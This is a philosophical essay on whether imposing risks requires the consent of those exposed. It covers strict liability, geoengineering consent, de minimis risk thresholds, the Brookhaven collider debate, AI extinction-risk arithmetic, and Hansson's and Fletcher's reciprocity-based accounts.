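In *Good Engineers Need Good Laws*, the philosopher Henk Zandvoort (2005) tries to keep consent as a requirement. He starts from everyone's right to be protected from the consequences of other people's actions. He adds that anyone who violates another person's right loses that same right, but only as far as others need to correct the violation and prevent further ones. If the factory's owners go ahead without everyone's consent and their emissions ruin a neighbour's orchard, others may force them to repair the damage or pay for it in full.

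Lawyers generally call liability strict when the victim doesn't have to prove fault. Zandvoort means something stronger, liability that is unconditional and unlimited. The owners would have to pay however careful they had been, and could not use a limited company to cap what they owed. He says private law was much closer to this standard until well into the nineteenth century, when governments relaxed it to encourage new technology. He blames that change for many of today's poorly controlled risks.

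His summary of the 2005 paper doesn't mention the paralysis argument, but his position implies a partial answer. A refusal doesn't stop an activity if money can make good the damage. It only prevents the owners from escaping full liability. A driver could set off without 10,000 signatures if she paid for every fence she knocked down. This avoids stalemate, but only by replacing the neighbour's veto with a claim to compensation.

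The answer doesn't extend to harm that nobody can repair. Zandvoort acknowledges that many possible consequences of technology are irreparable. He calls the informed consent of everyone exposed "unconditionally desirable" for activities that threaten such harm and for the laws that regulate those activities, and he denies that a majority decision can supply it. But death is irreparable, and both cars and the fertiliser factory can kill people, so the demand for everyone's consent still applies to the cases the critics had in mind.

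The word "desirable" is somewhat ambiguous. If Zandvoort means that one refusal makes a deadly activity wrong, he keeps the veto but has no answer to the paralysis argument. If he means only that unanimity would be much better, he avoids paralysis but gives up the veto where people have most reason to want it. Zandvoort (2008), in *Risk zoning and risk decision making*, more firmly calls informed consent a requirement, alongside strict liability. There he asks how operators of nuclear power plants could obtain the consent of the people at risk, and he considers using maps of the risk around a plant to inform them. Such a map could show a resident what she was being asked to accept, but it would not settle what happens if she refuses.

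Liability also has practical limits. *Evaluation of Legal Liability for Technological Risks* (2011), which defends the same standard, discusses how hard it is to prove that an activity caused a harm and to ensure that the responsible party can pay. Since nobody could tell which deaths the factory's emissions had caused, a widower would probably never win his case, and the owners' unlimited liability might cost them nothing.

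Because of these limits, *Evaluation of Legal Liability for Technological Risks* accepts that regulating an activity in advance may be more attractive than relying on lawsuits afterwards. But it argues that liability should remain unconditional and unlimited unless everyone exposed has consented to the regulation. It finds no area of international law that fully meets this standard. The standard is the more practical part of the position because governments could move towards it without getting anyone's consent, but a promise of full compensation is of little use to people who fear being killed.

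### Consenting to a different climate

The problem is largest in scale for geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. One proposal is to inject sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight. Nobody could opt out of the result, and people not yet born would live with it. The Oxford Principles, a set of guidelines, nevertheless recommend that researchers notify and consult the people their work affects, and "ideally" obtain their prior informed consent.

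Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, examines three kinds of consent that such a recommendation might involve. Explicit consent is direct agreement, the kind a patient gives. Wong thinks it is practically impossible to get this from everyone geoengineering would affect, and implausible that everyone would agree. Future people cannot be asked, and even present people might not give valid consent, because scientists are deeply uncertain about the effects and people have no way to avoid them.

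Under implied consent, an analyst infers, without asking people, that they would accept a new risk because of what they have accepted in a similar situation. Suppose a neighbour of the fertiliser factory drives to work and runs a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on the road each year. The factory's emissions are a hundred times less dangerous, so the analyst could conclude that she consents to them, even if she is protesting against them. Wong classes implied consent as an indirect form of actual consent, but the neighbour has agreed only to drive. Wong objects that the method needs an objective measure for comparing risks, and that it assumes people apply the same values in different areas of life and keep them over time. The method also lets whoever claims to know the measure and the values decide for everyone else.

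The third kind is hypothetical consent, which Wong considers perhaps the easiest to use. It can be based on what fully rational people would accept in an ideal world, or on what people would accept under conditions closer to our own, with unequal power and scarce resources. If the imagined agreement has authority only because the conditions are fair, one could appeal to their fairness and leave consent out. Since geoengineering may affect people's ideas of a good life, Wong doubts that any set of conditions would be acceptable to everyone.

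Wong finds fault with all three kinds of consent but rules none of them out. He describes an approach that would choose between them according to the technique and the political beliefs of the people affected. Because explicit consent to sulphate injection is so hard to obtain, this approach would tend to lead to one of the other kinds. He also argues that people who insist on explicit consent usually do so because they favour participatory democracy, in which a decision is legitimate only if those subject to it have taken part. People who prefer to let elected representatives decide may see no need for explicit consent. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, whom he cites, moved towards this view. They proposed informed consent as a guideline for geoengineering research in 2009, then replaced it in 2013 with approval by legitimate political institutions.

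The link with participatory democracy explains only part of the demand for explicit consent. Many people who are content to let a parliament set their taxes would deny that it may authorise surgery on them without their consent. Their objection concerns what others may do to a person, whatever the form of government. Wong treats it as a separate question whether imposing a serious risk on somebody without her consent is wrong, and he concentrates on political legitimacy. His argument therefore barely addresses the moral case for a veto.

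A defender of actual consent can also object that, when explicit consent is impossible to get, this approach looks for another kind that is available. Medical research ethics is more cautious. The Declaration of Helsinki singles out people who cannot give or refuse consent as needing special protection, and *Climate Change and Professional Responsibility* extends the point to future generations and to nations with little political power. On that view, being unable to ask people for consent is a reason to expose them to less danger.

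A strict requirement of actual consent might rule out sulphate injection altogether. But the people who cannot refuse geoengineering could not refuse global warming either. Suppose a country with deadly heatwaves wants the injections, and another refuses because it fears losing its monsoon. The refusal protects the second country's population but leaves the first's in a danger it never agreed to. The second country can reply that it did not cause the heat and that the largest emitters owe the remedy. That may be fair, but the reply depends on who caused the danger rather than on consent, since neither population consented to the risk it faces.

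## Risks too small to need consent

A consent rule could limit the veto to serious dangers by setting a de minimis threshold, a level of risk below which exposure requires no consent. The name comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles". With such a threshold, people could drive or light coal fires without getting consent from everyone they expose to risk.

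Fiksel, in *De Minimis Risk*, observes that American statutes on environmental and technological hazards often contain absolute requirements that nobody can realistically meet. If a law forbids every risk, officials have to decide which risks to overlook. A rule requiring consent to every risk raises the same question.

### Where regulators draw the line

Hansson found that people most often propose limits of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million for lethal risks, with hardly any proposals above 1 in 10,000. He reports these figures as what people accept, and doesn't claim that the risks are acceptable.

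Official rules use both 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million as thresholds. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about carcinogens, but the state's regulations waive the warning if a lifetime of exposure would cause no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reports that Britain's National Radiological Protection Board used 1 in a million for nuclear waste sites. Operators had to keep the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people below 1 in 100,000, and keep looking for reductions until it was below 1 in a million.

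The Californian figure covers a lifetime and the British one a single year. The fertiliser factory's yearly risk of one in a million equals the British figure, but its fifty-year risk of 1 in 20,000 is five times the Californian one. Unless the rule specifies a period, the factory's owners can choose whichever suits them.

Neither limit was designed to settle who may refuse a risk. Below the Board's lower figure, an operator may stop looking for improvements. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it, since a patient may accept a high risk of side effects for a cure without ignoring that risk. A threshold for consent could be more modest than either limit. The owners could build without asking the neighbours, but they might still have to count the expected deaths, fit better filters and pay for any harm.

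### Stealing a pin

Robert Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could set a probability below which a risk needs no consent. In the tradition he had in mind, "stealing a penny or a pin or anything from someone violates his rights". Since that tradition sets no minimum size for harms that are certain to occur, he saw no basis for it to set a minimum probability for harms that might occur.

Hansson concedes that a small chance of a large harm need not count the same as a small harm. But he still thinks the comparison is relevant, because rights theories protect each person so uncompromisingly that they provide no principled threshold for either the size or the probability of a harm.

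If a death costs $10 million, as in the earlier example, a one-in-a-million chance of death costs $10. If the threshold for needing consent were slightly above that probability, a neighbour would have a right against anyone who took a penny from her, but no right to refuse a yearly risk that costs a thousand times as much. The threshold would have to fall to one in a billion to bring that cost down to a penny, and Nozick's tradition forbids taking even a penny without consent.

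A defender might answer that a thief treats the pin as his own, whereas a driver doesn't treat other people's lives as hers. This explains why petty theft is wrong even when it does little damage. But it makes the wrong depend on the agent's attitude, so it would also excuse large risks imposed with equally innocent intentions.

Hansson concludes that any probability limit would have to come from outside the theory of rights. This doesn't clearly defeat a consent theory, which also leaves legislators to set the age at which people can consent. But an age limit is a rough measure of the capacity to decide, which already matters in a consent theory. A limit on risk seems to rest on how hard it would be to ask everyone, or on how much other people would lose if they had to stop. If someone may make toast without permission because its value to them outweighs the danger to someone else, then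 one person's benefit overrides another's refusal after all. And if a parliament sets the limit, some of the people it binds would have chosen a lower one.

Lundgren and Stefánsson discuss several attempts by the philosopher Martin Peterson and others to find a less arbitrary limit. One proposal is to ignore an artificial risk that is no larger than the natural risk of the same kind. But some natural risks, such as radon gas, are serious, and some artificial risks have no natural counterpart. If the limit is a fixed number, one can ask why anyone should ignore a risk of 1 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million. Peterson himself answers that the limit is vague. Some risks are clearly negligible and others clearly are not, but nobody can say exactly where the change comes.

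A vague threshold looks less arbitrary, but it works badly with a veto, because a neighbour either can stop the factory or cannot. The factory's risk is in the range where people disagree about whether consent is needed.

### Adding and dividing

Suppose an event has probability *p* on each of *n* independent occasions. The chance of escaping it once is 1 − *p*, and the chance of escaping it every time is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

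1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

When *n* times *p* is small, the result is very close to *n* times *p*.

If a neighbour faces a thousand separate hazards, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing her this year, her total risk is just under 1 in 1,000. Over fifty years it is about 4.9 per cent. If consent were needed only above a threshold slightly higher than one in a million, she could refuse none of these hazards, though she could refuse a single plant with the same total risk.

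Applying the threshold to a person's total risk would also cause problems. Most people's total is already well above one in a million from traffic alone. If every addition to a total above the threshold needs consent, the exemption disappears and the residents can block one another again. If only the source that takes a person over the threshold needs consent, the thousandth factory needs her consent even though it is no more dangerous than the first, which did not.

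The formula also lets anyone who can choose what counts as one risk divide a large risk into parts too small to need consent. For example, the woman whose house receives all the emissions has a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so each half-hour of production gives her a chance of death of about 1 in 1.7 million. If the owners treated each half-hour as a separate act, they would never need her consent. They could get the same result by dividing the plant among enough subsidiaries.

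A regulator could stop this by treating everything the plant does over its lifetime as one imposition. That is reasonable for a factory with one owner. With traffic it is harder to say whether the unit should be a trip, a driver or all the cars in town. A single trip imposes almost no risk, but the cars together kill people, and no single driver is responsible for the total.

The number *n* can also stand for the people exposed. With a one-in-a-million risk to each person per year, and independent deaths, the formula gives these results:

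| People exposed | Expected deaths a year | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Very small risks are awkward for a consent theorist when many people face them. Defenders of actual consent argue that a woman's claim does not shrink because 9,999 other people are also endangered. By the same reasoning, it should not grow. If a one-in-a-million annual risk of death is too small to need her consent when she is the only person exposed, it is still too small when ten million people each face it and about ten of them die each year. The theorist can accept that result or add up small risks to different people, but many people turned to consent because they objected to that kind of addition.

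### A sure death in small pieces

Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that rational decision-makers should not use de minimis thresholds, and they base this argument on the number of people exposed. Peterson had written that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of 10<sup>−12</sup>, one in a trillion, is negligible. In a world of 10<sup>20</sup> people, that risk would mean 100 million expected deaths. They conclude that any workable threshold has to depend on context, including how many people are exposed.

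But then somebody has to decide how to group the people at risk. Suppose a chemical exposes ten million people, living in a thousand towns of 10,000, to a one-in-a-million risk of death. Each town council finds a 1 per cent chance of a single death among its residents and dismisses it. Across all the towns, about ten deaths are expected, so officials who apply the principle town by town can end up ignoring a practically certain death.

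If regulators apply the rule to the whole population instead, they also have to consider the long run, including other chemicals that companies will introduce later. No regulator can predict all that, so a rule meant to save regulators effort would require more analysis than they can do.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that ignoring small risks completely can violate state-wise dominance, the principle in decision theory that an option is preferable if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in some. In their example, an analyst has to rank two paints for a playground solely by their effects on health. The paints are identical except that one is harmless and the other can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. An analyst who ignores this tiny risk has to rank the paints as equal, although the harmless one is better if such a child comes to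 play and no worse if none does.

This objection is weaker against a threshold for consent. A town could deny parents a veto over such a small risk and still require the council to buy the harmless paint. The problem of the thousand towns is more serious, because a consent threshold that varied with the number of people exposed would also depend on how officials grouped them.

Some defenders of de minimis rules argue on practical grounds. If very small risks usually cost more to eliminate than larger ones, a simple cut-off might lead a busy regulator to roughly the same decisions as a full analysis. In *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, Aven and Seif (2022) draw on approaches to risk that consider uncertainty as well as probability. They conclude that the principle is a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice" (quoted in Stefánsson and Lundgren,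 2022, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*).

Considering uncertainty is sensible, since a well-tested estimate of one in a million deserves more trust than a guess, but it doesn't answer the objection about the towns. Lundgren and Stefánsson had already pointed out in 2020 that the problems they raise occur at every level of uncertainty for which somebody sets a threshold. The practical defence, that a threshold saves time, is more persuasive, but a neighbour may wonder why saving the regulator time justifies taking away her right to refuse.

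Another proposal lets people ignore an outcome if it would be sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. Smith defends a version of it in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. A win for a particular lottery ticket is not abnormal, however long the odds, but an explosion in a sound, well-maintained boiler would be, and people would look for an explanation. If each of two accidents would be abnormal, it would also be abnormal for at least one of them to happen, which makes it harder to get round the threshold by dividing a risk into parts. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, give three arguments against this theory. Smith has responded to them and suggested ways to modify the theory.

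If applied to consent, this test would probably exempt the toaster, because it would cause a fire only if something went wrong. It might not exempt the factory if routine emissions occasionally cause cancer, since this happens when the plant is working normally. The neighbours might then keep their veto even though their risk is small.

### Dangers that no study can find

Another proposal is to ignore risks whose effects scientists cannot detect. The Health Physics Society, an American organisation of radiation safety specialists, took roughly this position in 1996. It recommended against calculating numerical risks for doses below 5 rem in one year or 10 rem over a lifetime, not counting natural background radiation.

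Hansson calls this position untenable, because undetectable effects can be large. By his rule of thumb, studies can miss an added lifetime risk of 1 in 100, whereas the usual proposals for a negligible risk run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. So a risk could be 100 to 10,000 times the proposed limit and still go undetected. Hansson calls this difference the "ethical gap" and says that surprisingly few risk assessors know about it.

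Detection also depends on how common the disease already is. Hansson compares the substance whose five extra cases of lung cancer go unnoticed with another that causes a rare liver cancer in five people out of 1,000. Hardly anyone gets that cancer otherwise, so doctors can identify all five victims. The two substances are equally dangerous, but a rule based on detection would exempt only the one that causes lung cancer.

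Hansson suggests using safety factors to bridge the gap between the risks studies can detect and the smaller risks people accept. Someone who accepts risks up to 1 in 100,000 would need a factor of 1,000 between the dose at which studies can detect harm and the dose regulators permit. The calculation still requires assumptions about the effects of doses too low to study.

Any exemption from consent for small risks is less secure because estimates of those risks are hard to check. The factory owners' model puts a neighbour's risk over fifty years at 1 in 20,000. If the model understated the risk by a factor of 200, the true figure would be 1 in 100, and a study might still not detect it. The neighbour would lose her veto because of an estimate that no observation could confirm and that the people who want to build the factory may have paid for.

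### A small chance of killing everyone

A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of death, the same as living beside the factory for a year. If only the risk to each person matters, a threshold that exempts the factory also exempts a project with this chance of killing everybody.

In the late 1990s, physicists had to consider such a possibility at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which was preparing to collide gold nuclei in a new accelerator. Some people worried that the collisions might produce "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert ordinary matter into more of their own kind until they consumed the Earth. Theory gave strong reasons to think this impossible. Two groups of physicists also looked for evidence from similar collisions that cosmic rays have caused in nature for billions of years. One group relied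 on the survival of the Moon, and the other on the rate at which stars explode. The second group's main result was that ten years of experiments had less than a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth, a bound it called "safe and stringent".

Kent disagreed. He noted that 2 in 100 million is comparable to an American's annual chance of dying in a shark attack, which few people worry about. But multiplied by the roughly six billion people then alive, it allows up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious bound, about 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000. These were upper limits, and Kent accepted that the true risk might be zero, but he asked whether the limits alone were enough reassurance. He thought the experiment would never have won approval if everyone had known it would kill exactly 120 people, and that a risk-averse public should regard the small chance of catastrophe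 as at least as bad. The head of CERN's safety panel told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

Kent derived a stricter standard from the British limits for nuclear waste. If regulators won't accept more than a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing about five people, the yearly risk of killing everyone should, in proportion, be well below 10<sup>−15</sup>. Including future generations lowered his limit to 10<sup>−22</sup>. Critics had suggested that such limits would make progress impossible. Kent replied that nobody had shown this, and that at Brookhaven more theoretical work and a gradual start could have considerably reduced the bounds on the risk.

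Kent also discusses a more permissive standard, which he calls the argument of dominant risk. Under it, a new risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks humanity already faces, or smaller than the natural risks it cannot avoid. An asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in a hundred million years. People might survive such an impact, so the yearly risk of extinction from one is perhaps one in a billion. The "asteroid test" permits artificial risks below that level, which is a million times higher than Kent's limit of 10<sup>−15</sup>.

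Kent reports that many thoughtful people find the argument reasonable, but he disagrees. He replies that everyone now alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, yet an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that natural causes kill far more. His reply seems right, at least where consent is concerned. Nobody agreed to the risk from asteroids, so that risk cannot show that people have agreed to any other. It may also be avoidable, since engineers are working on ways to deflect asteroids.

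### How much risk for how much knowledge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applies similar arithmetic to GPT-5, which OpenAI was then about to release. If the model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product.

Very different risks can have the same expected death toll. If eight billion people each faced an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, between 7,700 and 8,300 of them would almost certainly die. A single one-in-a-million risk of extinction would almost certainly kill no one, but it could kill all eight billion. Häggström is cautious about the expected-toll calculation for this reason. Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms leads towards Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite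 reward should decide how a person lives. He gives the 8,000 expected deaths serious weight but won't declare the risk forbidden on that basis alone. He accepts that some risks are too small to matter, such as a risk of 10<sup>−30</sup>.

Lewis (2023), in "Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian", points out that people routinely take precautions or buy insurance against one-in-a-million risks. Such probabilities are therefore too ordinary to dismiss as a philosopher's puzzle. This behavior also counts against treating one in a million as a natural threshold below which nobody could reasonably object.

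People have also proposed much higher limits. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?*, defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe she would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote in 2023, while working at OpenAI, that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

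In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explains that he had not meant this as a forecast. When pressed for one, he also gave about a 2 per cent chance that the race to build generative AI would be central to human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would be central to saving humanity. Häggström, who thinks the current danger is much greater, uses the Faust parameter more broadly, for the risk someone would accept for AI's benefits in general.

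A 2 per cent risk is not de minimis on any of these proposals. It is 20,000 times one in a million, and for eight billion people it means 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson would accept it because he values the possible knowledge highly, but others may value it less. If extinction risks required everyone's actual consent, the lowest Faust parameter in the world would set the limit, and for some people it is surely zero. A de minimis threshold would remove those people's veto over risks below the threshold, but it would not help anyone who wanted to impose a risk as high as 2 per cent.

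In his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replied to Aaronson that nobody should stake everything on one bet, however good it is. He conceded that every technology carries some chance of destroying the world, and put that chance at one in a hundred billion for the first vaccination. He also agreed that never building AI would be a loss.

Repeating such bets increases the total risk. Häggström warns that if 2 per cent is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new model from other companies. After 35 independent releases, the chance of extinction would be 1 − 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 51 per cent, even though no single release had exceeded the limit.

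The risks from the releases might not be independent. If the 2 per cent reflects doubt about one shared question, such as whether current methods can control any advanced AI, the first few releases might settle it, and the total risk could stay close to 2 per cent. But later models will probably be more capable, so each could be more dangerous than the last.

A limit on total risk would prevent this buildup. To keep the combined risk of 35 independent releases to 2 per cent, the risk from each would have to stay below about 1 in 1,700. But somebody would have to decide in advance how many releases there would be and how to divide the allowance among competing companies. A company that used the whole allowance would leave none for the others, even if their models were safer or more useful.

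## Exchanging risks on fair terms

A threshold exempts small risks regardless of what the people exposed to them get in return. Hansson's own solution starts with what they get. He thinks the right against risk is defeasible, so he has to say what can override it, which he calls the exemption problem. The problem arises for almost any view because, as McCarthy writes in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, some risks are permissible only if the person exposed consents, and others are permissible without her consent.

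### From net benefit to a fair system

Hansson tests five rules. The first is the collectivist principle behind conventional risk analysis, under which a greater benefit to anyone justifies a risk. He rejects it because of cases like a polluting industry in Sweden. The industry's benefits to the country outweigh the pollution's harm to health, but the neighbours bear all of the health risk and get a much smaller share of the benefits.

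His second rule, the individualist principle, requires that the benefit go to the person exposed to the risk. The Stockholm resident gains nothing from strangers' driving, and they gain nothing from hers, so they could use this rule to stop each other from driving.

They would all be better off if they let one another drive, and the third rule permits this. It allows a risk that is part of a system in which several people face the same risk, if the exposed person's benefits from the system outweigh that risk. The resident still gains nothing from other people's trips, but she gains from her own. This is the simplest form of reciprocity, which requires that people who face others' risks either be allowed to impose comparable risks themselves or share fairly in the benefits.

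The third rule is still too strict, because under it people may exchange, in Hansson's phrase, "apples for apples, but not apples for pears". He imagines two people who live near different factories, far apart. Neither uses the product of the nearby factory, but each uses the product of the other one, so each carries a small risk for the other's benefit. The third rule forbids both factories, since neither person gains anything from the factory that endangers them. The fourth rule permits both, because it allows any risk that is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

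A made-up example shows why people might want such a system. Suppose there are a hundred towns of 10,000 people, each with one plant that makes something different from the others. Every plant gives every resident of every town $4 a year in benefits. It also gives the people in its own town a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, which costs each of them $10 if a death costs $10 million. The local plant by itself leaves a resident $6 worse off, so she has reason to refuse it. If every town refuses its plant, nobody gets any benefits, but if they all accept, each resident gets $400 in benefits for a $10 risk, a net gain of $390.

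Hansson objects to the fourth rule by describing a society with two classes of workers. The higher class leads a protected life and the lower class does the dangerous jobs. The lower class is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, but that is enough to satisfy the rule. The same thing could happen among the towns. If one town had to host 39 of the hundred plants, its residents would get $400 in benefits for $390 of risk, leaving them $10 ahead. People in the other towns, with at most one plant each, would be $390 or $400 ahead.

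The fifth rule therefore allows others to put a person at risk only as part of a social system of risk-taking that is equitable as well as advantageous to her. Hansson calls this a preliminary proposal and leaves open what a fair share is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such a system could have to remove, or compensate for, social inequalities that disease and disability cause. For example, a resident with weak lungs might face thirty times the usual risk from her local plant. She would still be $100 ahead, so she could object only on grounds of equity.

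Under Hansson's rule, somebody who wants to build a plant has to give reasons why a particular woman, whom Hansson calls Ms. Smith, should be the one to face the risk, whereas conventional analysis requires him to show that the risk is worth taking. Even if he succeeds, he may still owe her something. Hansson and Peterson (2001), in *Rights, risks, and residual obligations*, list the main duties that remain for those who impose risks: to compensate and inform the people exposed, make improvements, try to learn more about the danger and take a suitable attitude towards it.

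### Reciprocity in the courts

Lawyers had already used reciprocity to decide who should pay for accidents. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, describes two approaches that courts take. One compares costs and benefits, and the victim bears her own loss if the activity was worth its risks to the community. The other, which he prefers, is limited to the two parties. The victim can recover damages if the injurer exposed her to a risk greater than, and different in kind from, the risks she imposed on him. Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, traces the first approach to utilitarian criteria and the second to Kantian principles.

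Two aeroplanes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally. If they collide, neither side owes the other anything unless somebody flew or maintained a plane carelessly. A homeowner poses no comparable danger to the planes above her, so if one crashes into her house, the plane's owner has to pay even if nobody was careless. Fletcher bases this distinction on a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else.

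He uses the idea to explain *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s involving a mine operator also named Fletcher. Water from a neighbour's new reservoir broke through an abandoned shaft and flooded the mine. The reservoir was lawful, and the careless engineers were independent contractors, but the courts made the reservoir's owner pay. In the theorist's view, the owner was liable because the mine posed no similar danger to the reservoir. He thinks the case would have gone the other way in textile country, where the neighbours would have had mills, dams and reservoirs of their own.

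The fertiliser factory's neighbours don't expose its owners to any risk comparable to its emissions, so they could claim compensation if they fell ill, but they could not stop the factory. Fletcher accepts that society may need to distribute risks unequally, and he denies that a person can forbid an activity because it gives her more than her share of risk. In a Minnesota case from 1910, a captain kept his ship tied to a dock through a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The court thought he had acted reasonably but still awarded the dock's owner compensation. An earlier decision had let captains shelter at a dock without its owner's consent, so the owner had no power to send the ship away.

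Fletcher uses reciprocity to decide who pays for an activity that may go ahead in any case, whereas Hansson uses it to help decide whether the activity may go ahead at all. Fletcher says that a driver has waived some of her security in order to drive, so she has no claim if another careful driver injures her. On Hansson's view she might have a claim, because her right to be free of the risk still exists even though it has been overridden.

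Deciding which risks cancel out is hard. Fletcher is fairly sure that one man's dog offsets his neighbour's cat. He is less sure about a car and a bicycle, or about someone who plays baseball in the street and someone who hunts quail in the woods behind his house. He also asks whether all the farmers in a district, or only half of them, must spray crops from the air before the risk counts as reciprocal. Hansson's final rule removes the need to match risks of the same kind, but it requires comparing all the risks and benefits in a society.

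Steigleder objects to both versions. If reciprocity means that people impose the same risk on one another, it leaves out pedestrians and cyclists who do not drive. If it means that all the risks balance out, it is hard to tell whether they do. He proposes asking instead whether a general ban would restrict people's freedom too much. On his account, people may usually impose a risk if the harm is unlikely and would be minor or almost fully repairable with money. They may also impose a deadly risk, such as driving, if they can control it by taking care. Other risks need a special justification, such as the explicit consent of the people affected.

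This handles the pedestrian case more neatly than Hansson's rule does, although "controllable" overstates how safe the activity is, since it kills pedestrians every year. It helps less with the factory. If the owners cannot prevent their routine emissions from occasionally killing someone, no amount of care makes the risk permissible, and they need another justification. If that justification is consent, each of the 10,000 neighbours can again veto the risk.

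Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, argues that two other considerations override the lack of reciprocity: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who gets the benefits. He is criticizing Fletcher's account of who should pay, but his argument also bears on Hansson's rule. That rule already considers who benefits but does not mention avoidability. Read literally, it could permit a plant whose owners had left out a cheap filter, as long as the system as a whole stayed fair and advantageous. The duty to improve partly corrects this.

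### Who decides what is good for her

Hansson's final rule requires the system to work to the exposed person's advantage, but it does not specify who decides whether it does. If each neighbour of the fertiliser factory decides for herself, anyone who sincerely believes that she loses can stop the factory. This power is narrower than a right to refuse for any reason, since she could not block a factory that she admitted was good for her. But nobody can check whether she is sincere, and some people will sincerely disagree with the figures. If each neighbour independently has a one in 1,000 chance of disagreeing, the chance that all 10,000 judge themselves better off is one in 22,000, the same as the chance of unanimous consent.

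If a regulator decides instead, the factory can open without anyone having to ask the neighbours. The rule then resembles the individualist principle with a fairness condition added. Hansson says the rule treats the person exposed to the risk as "a sovereign individual who has a right to a fair treatment". She may well get fair treatment, but it is odd to call her sovereign when someone else decides what is to her advantage.

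This means that Hansson's rule offers little to people who wanted consent because they don't trust officials to weigh up their lives for them. It doesn't refute Hansson, who had already rejected actual consent as a test.

As a compromise, the regulator could do the arithmetic with the neighbour's own values. A researcher at Stockholm University similarly argues that the strength of a person's right against a risk depends on her attitude to risk, because that attitude is evidence of how much she values what the right protects. In the example of the hundred towns, a resident who would pay $500 a year to be rid of her local risk loses $100 under the system, although by the official figure she gains $390. But her values are hard to find out. If the regulator asks her, she has a reason to exaggerate, and a high enough number works as a veto. If he infers them from how she drives or what she eats,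 he has to assume that she values risks in the same way everywhere, which is the assumption Wong objected to in implied consent.

Hansson raises a related objection to theories that rely on what people would agree to in an imagined contract. He points out that there is no single rule for choosing under uncertainty that everyone can be assumed to accept. His own rule faces the same problem, because one resident may judge a system by its average results and another by the worst it could do to her. They can then disagree about whether it benefits them even if they accept every figure.

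Hansson's later book, *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), suggests a reply. It combines justice with equal influence over decisions. Roughly, a person should have as much influence over her exposure as everyone in a similar position can have without losing the benefits that justify the risk. Ten thousand neighbours could not each have a veto under this rule, because they would then probably lose the factory. They could still question the emissions model, help choose the site and share in the final decision.

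The demand for influence is more useful where few people are at risk. In the variation where the chimney directs all its emissions at one house, only one woman is at risk. If the owners can redirect the chimney cheaply, nobody loses much by letting her decide, so equal influence gives her something close to a veto, which seems right. For most people, though, influence falls well short of consent. A neighbour can argue against the factory, lose, and breathe the emissions anyway. Someone also has to judge which benefits justify the risk, and whether giving the neighbour more influence would sacrifice them.

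### Better off than what?

An advantage has to be measured against a baseline. The lower class in Hansson's example is slightly better off than it would be outside society, which suggests that he uses life outside society as the baseline. Hardly anyone today could live that way, and even a hermit in the woods would breathe other people's smoke. Life outside society would also be so hard that almost any system would count as an improvement.

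Whether someone counts as better or worse off can depend on the baseline. A resident of one of the hundred towns is $390 better off than if there were no plants at all, but $6 worse off than if every town except hers had a plant. If filters halved every local risk and reduced the benefit of each plant from $4 to $3.98, she would get $398 in benefits for a $5 risk. She is therefore $3 worse off than if all the plants had filters.

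It seems unreasonable for her to insist on the second comparison, since not every town can be the only one without a plant. Her complaint about the filters is much stronger, because everyone else could make it too and everyone would gain if the owners addressed it. So a defender of Hansson's rule might compare the existing system with others that would be open to everybody.

But there are many such systems, and they favour different people. One might put the plants where the fewest people live, which is hard on villages, and another might put them where land is cheap, which is hard on the poor. Choosing between them requires a view of what people owe one another. The requirement of advantage therefore gives people little protection by itself. Most of the protection has to come from the requirement that the system be "equitable", which Hansson has specified least.

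### People who do not want the bargain

Old Order Amish families in North America generally do not own cars, but they drive horse-drawn buggies on roads they share with cars. They get some benefit from motor traffic, since lorries carry their produce and an ambulance may come when they need one. But using the system does not mean they accept it. A farmer who accepts a lift to hospital has not agreed that a car society is good for him, any more than someone who breathes the town's air has agreed to its coal fires.

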